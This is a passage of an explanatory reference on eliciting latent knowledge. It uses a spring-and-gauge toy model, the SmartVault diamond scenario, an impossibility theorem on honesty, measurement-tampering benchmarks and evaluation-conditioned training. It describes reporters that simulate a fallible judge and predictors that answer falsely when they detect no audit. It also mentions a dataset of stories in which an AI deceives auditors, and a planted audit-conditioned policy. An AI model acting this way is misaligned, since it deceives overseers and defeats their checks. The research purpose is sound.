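$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The argument factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong, since at $x = 0$ this gives $-1$ and the expression equals 1. ChatGPT produced a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The theorem is true and the computer accepts the proof, but the argument that a person would read is still wrong.

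Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a proof that OpenAI had released in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One bound in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A mathematician who studies the paper may therefore be learning an argument that nobody has checked.

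Faithful explanations can also be hard to follow. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all these results could use them to do new things. People can know that a theorem is true but lack the ideas they need to extend it.

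Verification works in mathematics because people can state the result they want in terms they understand, even if the proof is unreadable. The vault's owner can also state her question, but no computer can check from axioms whether a diamond is in a room. She could wait and check a prediction about the camera footage, but that would not settle the question either. Suppose the AI gives her a valid proof that its plan keeps some quantity $Q$ above 1, where $Q$ is defined in the AI's own concepts. She can verify every step and still not know whether the diamond is safe, because she does not know what $Q$ means.

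## From predicting a physical system to answering an overseer honestly

Even if the vault's owner learned what $Q$ meant, she would still need a reporter that gives $Q$'s true value when she cannot check it. Physicists who examine a network trained on springs or orbits rarely have this problem. The network only predicts positions, and when researchers train a probe on its activations, they take the correct values from the simulation, so training never rewards the probe for matching a person's mistaken answer.

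In physics exercises, the predictor usually also doesn't search for plans or pursue goals, and the questions are about positions and forces, whereas an overseer will also ask about safety and harm. Researchers can easily add a fallible judge to these exercises, but would find these other gaps hard to fill.

### A gauge that stops at 2.0

The following experiment is this reference's own illustration and not a result. It uses the frictionless weight on a spring again, but people now see only a gauge, which shows the weight's position $x$ correctly up to 2.0 in either direction and then sticks:

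$$g(x) = \max(-2, \min(x, 2)).$$

A network receives the gauge's past readings and predicts future ones. If the weight swings out to 3.0, the gauge sticks at 2.0 for about 27% of each cycle and at −2.0 for another 27%. The network has to predict when the reading will start to fall, which depends on how far out the weight has gone. For a swing of amplitude $r$, the gauge sticks at each end for a time

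$$T = 2\arccos(2/r).$$

This is 1.29 for an amplitude of 2.5 and 1.68 for an amplitude of 3.0, in units where a whole cycle takes 6.28. A network that predicts accurately must therefore track the true position, or something from which one could calculate it.

Suppose someone trains a reporter to answer the question "Where is the weight?", using labels from people who read the gauge. If every labelled swing stays below 2.0, all the labels are correct. A direct translator reads the position from the network's state, a human simulator gives the gauge reading, and both match every label. But at the end of a full swing, the direct translator answers 3.0 and the human simulator answers 2.0.

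The amplitude-dependent translator was also right only in the labelled range, but nothing in particular about the training favoured it. Reporting the gauge reading is a more likely mistake because the network has to compute that reading anyway. Something similar may happen in realistic systems. Christiano and colleagues expect a predictor trained on the real world to contain a good model of people, which a reporter could reuse to work out what they would say, though their argument doesn't depend on this because a reporter could also learn to simulate people by itself. A physics network trained on true positions contains nothing like a judge, but the gauge adds a very simple one.

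An unfamiliar encoding can make the wrong reporter easier to learn than the right one. While the gauge is stuck, the network might store the time $\tau$ until the reading falls and the speed $v$ at which it will then fall, instead of the position. One can recover the position from these:

$$x = 2\cos\tau + v\sin\tau.$$

At the end of a swing to 3.0, $\tau$ is 0.84 and $v$ is 2.24. The formula gives 3.0 from these values, although no single number in the network equals 3.0. A reporter would never learn this formula from labels on swings below 2.0, because the gauge never sticks in those swings, and it could still copy the gauge's reading as easily as before.

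The gauge also offers a way to test two remedies that Christiano and colleagues consider. One penalises a reporter for using quantities that the predictor computes late. This favours the direct translator, because the network would normally work out the position before the reading. In their counterexample, a robber tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond, so what people will believe is settled before the diamond's fate is. Someone could likewise jam the gauge at 1.0 before the weight starts to move. The network could then predict the reading without working out anything about the swing, and the penalty would favour copying.

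The other remedy is to compare a reporter's answers to many different inputs and penalise inconsistencies. A reporter that copies the gauge will say that the weight stands still at 2.0 for 1.68 units of time and then suddenly moves off at a speed of 2.24. Anyone who knows how springs behave would reject this. Only one motion obeys the spring's law and fits the readings before and after, so if a reporter passes the check, its answers must be true. This works only because the checker knows the law. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a bad reporter can usually give consistent false answers, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth.

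A fair version of the experiment would therefore hide the law from the checkers and the labellers. A labeller who knew the law could calculate from earlier readings that the weight had reached 3.0. The experimenter could use people who know nothing about springs, or a program that only reads the gauge.

### Why correct labels do not guarantee honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that this kind of ambiguity is general. They use causal influence diagrams to describe training. The arrows in these graphs show which variables depend on which, and special nodes represent an AI system's decisions and the score that training tries to maximise. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the system has that variable's value when it decides. In their main example, a system receives three weather measurements and answers questions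 about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers do not observe it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

They distinguish truthfulness from honesty. The answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is truthful if $Y = y$. It is honest if no other value is more probable according to the system's own model $\mathcal{M}^A$ and the information $o$ that it has:

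$$\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid o) \ge \Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}.$$

A football referee who trusts linesmen with a 99% success rate is honest but wrong when he repeats one of their rare mistakes. If a system is capable enough and its information settles the answer, honest and truthful answers coincide. Developers can then encourage honesty by rewarding correct answers, as long as they know which answers are correct. (This definition covers only best guesses. A system that puts the chance of the diamond being safe at 60% gives an honest answer if it says "safe", which the owner might not find very reassuring.)

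A problem arises if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern the system can learn. Friedl and colleagues prove that every system that does as well as possible in training then gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess. This would happen with the gauge if the training data included swings to 3.0 labeled with the gauge's readings. Over such a swing, the mean squared difference between the true positions and the labels is about 0.28, while a copy of the gauge matches the labels exactly. Even a small share of these swings would give copying the gauge a lower loss than reporting the true positions.

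Their impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. If the training procedure does not favour any one of the systems that perform optimally in training, it may produce a system that simulates the evaluator. The proof compares the goal of giving the true value with the goal of giving the evaluator's value. These goals reward the same answers in training and different ones elsewhere, so performance in training cannot distinguish a system with one goal from a system with the other. The gauge is in this situation when every labelled swing stays below 2.0.

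The theorem is weaker than the paper's title. It shows that such a procedure cannot be guaranteed to produce an honest system, but gives no estimate of how often the procedure will fail. The result also depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. Real training procedures favour some networks over others that fit the data equally well, and developers can add penalties or examine the network's insides. Christiano and colleagues had made the same point informally in 2021, so they went on to look for penalties. Friedl and colleagues add a precise statement of the conditions and suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback that behaviour alone cannot.

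Skill at reading physics networks could carry over here, because a physicist who intervenes on a network uses evidence other than its answers to questions. Suppose she thinks she has found the true position in the gauge network. At the end of a swing to 3.0, she changes that value from 3.0 to 2.5. If she is right, the reading should stay at 2.0 at first, then start to fall after 0.64 units of time instead of 0.84. Changing a copy of the reading would not have this effect. She needs no labels above 2.0 for this test, but she needs the law of the spring to know that a delay of 0.64 means a distance of 2.5.

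The theorem does not address the translation problem that physics is meant to let people practice. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system's model has the same variables as the true model of its environment, that the developers agree on those variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. They acknowledge that this sets aside mismatches between ontologies, and they ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerned a variable with no counterpart in the system's model. Since the theorem holds when there is nothing to translate, learning to translate unfamiliar variables would not by itself make a system trained on human feedback honest.

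Some of their other results also require that an answer affects nothing except the score. The SmartVault violates that requirement if the owner uses the reporter's answers to decide which plan the vault carries out. The proof of the impossibility theorem does not depend on this condition.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have studied misleading measurements and unreliable judges mainly in language models. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets built at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. One represents the vault as short Python programs. Each program puts a "Diamond" object in a list, then runs one to four actions by a protector and three to five by a robber. It ends with three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed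 description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements are positive because the robber leaves an equally hard rock and the protector has rewritten the code behind the other two measurements.

A model first learns to predict the measurements, including the false ones. The task is then to make it detect whether the diamond is really there. The developers have 5,000 "trusted" programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, whose true answers they may not use. In 40% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements are positive and the diamond is there. In another 10%, all three are positive but the diamond is gone, so the diamond is missing from one in five of the untrusted programs with three positive measurements.

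Roger and colleagues score a detector $s$ by how often it ranks a real diamond above a fake one:

$$\text{score} = \Pr\big(s(\text{real}) > s(\text{fake})\big),$$

where "real" and "fake" are random programs in which all the measurements are positive. A detector that only judged whether the measurements would be positive would do no better than chance, which is 0.5. The task is easy for a model that trains on the true answers, so the difficulty is in getting it to make the distinction without them. The techniques that the researchers tried beat simple baselines on most of the datasets, but fell short of the best possible performance.

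Another dataset contains stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors instead. GPT-4 wrote the stories, 3,825 of which are for training, and also judged whether the company in each one really reached its target. The "true" answers are therefore a model's opinions. A physical simulation is better in this respect because it records the position directly. Roger's group also created the tampering themselves rather than training an AI that tampered on its own.

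More recently, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to get correct answers out of a model trained by an unreliable judge. A language model with seven billion parameters had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Before some technical adjustments, its reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it rejects a wrong answer,} \\ s & \text{if it accepts a wrong answer,} \\ \max(1, s) & \text{if it accepts a right answer,} \\ 0 & \text{if it rejects a right answer.} \end{cases}$$

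The number $s$ stands for how suggestible the judge is, which the prompt described to the model. It varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and whenever it was above 1, the model got more reward for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting it. After training, the researchers told the model that the judge was not suggestible at all, which they had never done during training.

| Training | False positives | Accuracy |
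|---|---|---|
| No description of the judge | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

These are averages over nine runs. The method worked well in six, but in the other three the model kept agreeing with users much as it had before training. For the model that received no descriptions, the two percentages add up to almost 100%, which suggests that it accepted nearly every answer. A model of this size can presumably add single digits, so the correct descriptions seem to have brought out an ability it already had.

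An experimenter could try the same with the weight on the spring, training the reporter on labels from gauges that stick at 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, with the limit stated each time, and then asking what a gauge that sticks at 10 would read. A reporter that had learned to cut off the true position at the stated limit would give the true position, 3.0. This relies on people knowing how their gauges fail. An overseer could always ask for the verdict of an ideal judge, but the training data would contain no example of correcting an error that nobody had thought of.

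Harris and colleagues train a model's behaviour without reading its activations, but they cite studies that examined models' internals. In one, a language model's hidden states helped predict whether a statement was true even when the text was misleading. In another, researchers searched the activations without using labels and found directions that track truth. Friedl and colleagues mention related work on "quirky" language models, which researchers made with hidden knowledge to test methods of extracting it, and on "activation oracles", language models trained to explain activations. Johnston and colleagues used quirky models to test their anomaly detectors, with mixed results.

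People who read activations can also mistake a belief about a fact for the fact itself. Someone looking for "there is a diamond" may instead find "a human thinks there is a diamond", since the two are always active together on ordinary examples. Christiano and colleagues suggest that their connections to other neurons might distinguish them. The intervention on the gauge network applies the same idea, since only the true position affects when the reading will fall.

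### Combining both difficulties

In all these language-model experiments, the overseers have the concepts they need. They know how to add and what it means for a Python list to contain an object. In the oddest dataset that Roger and colleagues built, the question is whether a passage met the last of a list of conditions, but even those conditions are in ordinary English. In the studies of springs, orbits and chess, a network could have been using unfamiliar concepts, but nobody trained a reporter to satisfy a fallible judge.

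None of the experiments described here combines an unfamiliar encoding with a reason to give false answers, although others may have tried it. Evidence from either kind of experiment therefore covers only half of the overseer's task. The Game of Life example in the appendix by Christiano and colleagues comes closest to combining them, since its observers have never heard of cells, but it is only a thought experiment.

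Success on each half might not carry over to the whole. One could find out with the gauge by training reporters under four conditions and asking each where the weight is at the end of a full swing:

| How the network stores the position | Correct labels for swings up to 3.0 | Correct labels only for swings below 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| As a plain number | Neither difficulty | Tests honesty alone |
| In an unfamiliar form | Tests translation alone | Tests both |

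Suppose that reporters answer 3.0 in three of the conditions but 2.0 when they face both difficulties. Someone who had tested honesty and translation separately would not have expected this. It is plausible because an unfamiliar encoding makes the direct translator more complicated without making the gauge harder to copy. If reporters answered 3.0 in every condition, that would be some evidence that separate experiments are informative, at least for simple systems.

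### Predictors that learn and plan

A more capable predictor might run a search or a learning process inside the trained network, which no spring model does. This is called learned optimisation. Christiano and colleagues tentatively see it and ontology identification as the two main difficulties in eliciting latent knowledge.

For example, a predictor might identify the objects in a scene and then train a small model to simulate how they interact. The small model may contain knowledge that appears nowhere else, so a reporter would need a new translation for each such model. Training could teach the reporter to find that translation honestly, but it could equally teach the reporter to look for whatever translation gives the answers people expect. The reporter would then act as a human simulator when it translates the small model.

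Physics offers a mild version of this. Kantamneni and colleagues looked in their transformers for a matrix that was different for every spring, yet they could usually find and change it when the springs were undamped. That is encouraging, but those networks filled in the values of a fixed formula and did not build a new model with its own structure.

A predictor might also plan. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that uses an internal model to choose which calculations to do to achieve a low loss. They worry that a sufficiently powerful system like this could tell whether an input could have come from its training data. If it answers questions to achieve a low loss, it has no reason to answer correctly when no loss will be computed. In the gauge example, a swing beyond 2.0 signals that nobody can check the answer. An experimenter who secretly recorded the true position could catch the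 false answers, but only if the system could not tell that it was being tested.

Experimenters could plant such behaviour by training a network to give the true position when its input is marked as audited and the gauge reading otherwise. They could then ask a second team to find the true position in both cases. This would test whether the team's methods work when a network's answers depend on whether anyone is checking. The test would not cover networks that arrive at such a policy through their own planning, which might also affect how they store the information.

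Christiano and colleagues are fairly sceptical of research that assumes either difficulty away in order to work on the other, because the hardest part may lie between them. This is a serious objection to practising on passive physics models, and it applies to some extent to their own report, which is mostly about ontology identification. They defend starting there by arguing that it is the base case. A solution for learned optimisers will probably have to apply some translation method repeatedly, and it is hard to work out how to do that before anyone has the method. If they are right, physics is a reasonable place to start, but we would learn little from success there about how much work remains.

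They also describe what they would do if they were handed a powerful AI with very little preparation. They would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if even one reported tampering. They think it plausible that this would work for ontology identification, but expect that it would almost certainly break down for large enough models that contain learned optimisers.

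### Safety, harm and other human concepts

Suppose a person is standing 2.8 from the centre of the weight's swing. The weight's position determines whether it will hit her, so a reporter that gives the right position can also warn of this danger. Physical facts can settle questions about harm in this way when people can say in physical terms what they want to avoid.

Other questions also depend on how people divide up the world. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes everything as constantly changing fields, and a person who asks whether a chair is the same one she sat on a minute ago. The AI may have no concept of an object that stays the same, but it should still answer yes, because the chair looks the same for the ordinary reason that nothing happened to it. If somebody had swapped it for a carefully chosen copy, it would look the same for a different reason. Physics experiments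 could include such questions because a simulation records every object's history, but the experimenter would still have to decide which histories people care about.

When a question is about values, there may be no record to check the answer against. In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a language model on politically slanted articles, with labels that described the slant, and then asked it for unbiased writing. Another language model rated 64.8% of its responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 82.0% for the original model before any of this training. The researchers treat the result as only a rough indication because the rater was closely related to the model that had written the articles. They also had no way to check the ratings against a true degree of even-handedness, as they could have checked a spring's position against a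 simulation.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave such questions out and think an overseer may not need them. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can put off the hard questions about what they want. Until then, people mainly need plain answers, such as whether the people on camera are really there and unharmed. Such answers are much more like the position of a weight than a judgement of even-handedness, so if this view is correct, it matters less that physics exercises don't involve values.

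The main exception they discuss is subtle manipulation. In their example, a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer leads someone to decide five years later to devote her time to making paperclips. She would still pass every check on whether she was alive, healthy and really there, and a reporter limited to plain questions could not distinguish the marketer's plan from random noise in her surroundings. They hope to deal with this by comparing many possible futures that look equally good to her in advance, since in nearly all of them she would have watched a different advertisement and would not care about paperclips. They have not worked out how to do this.
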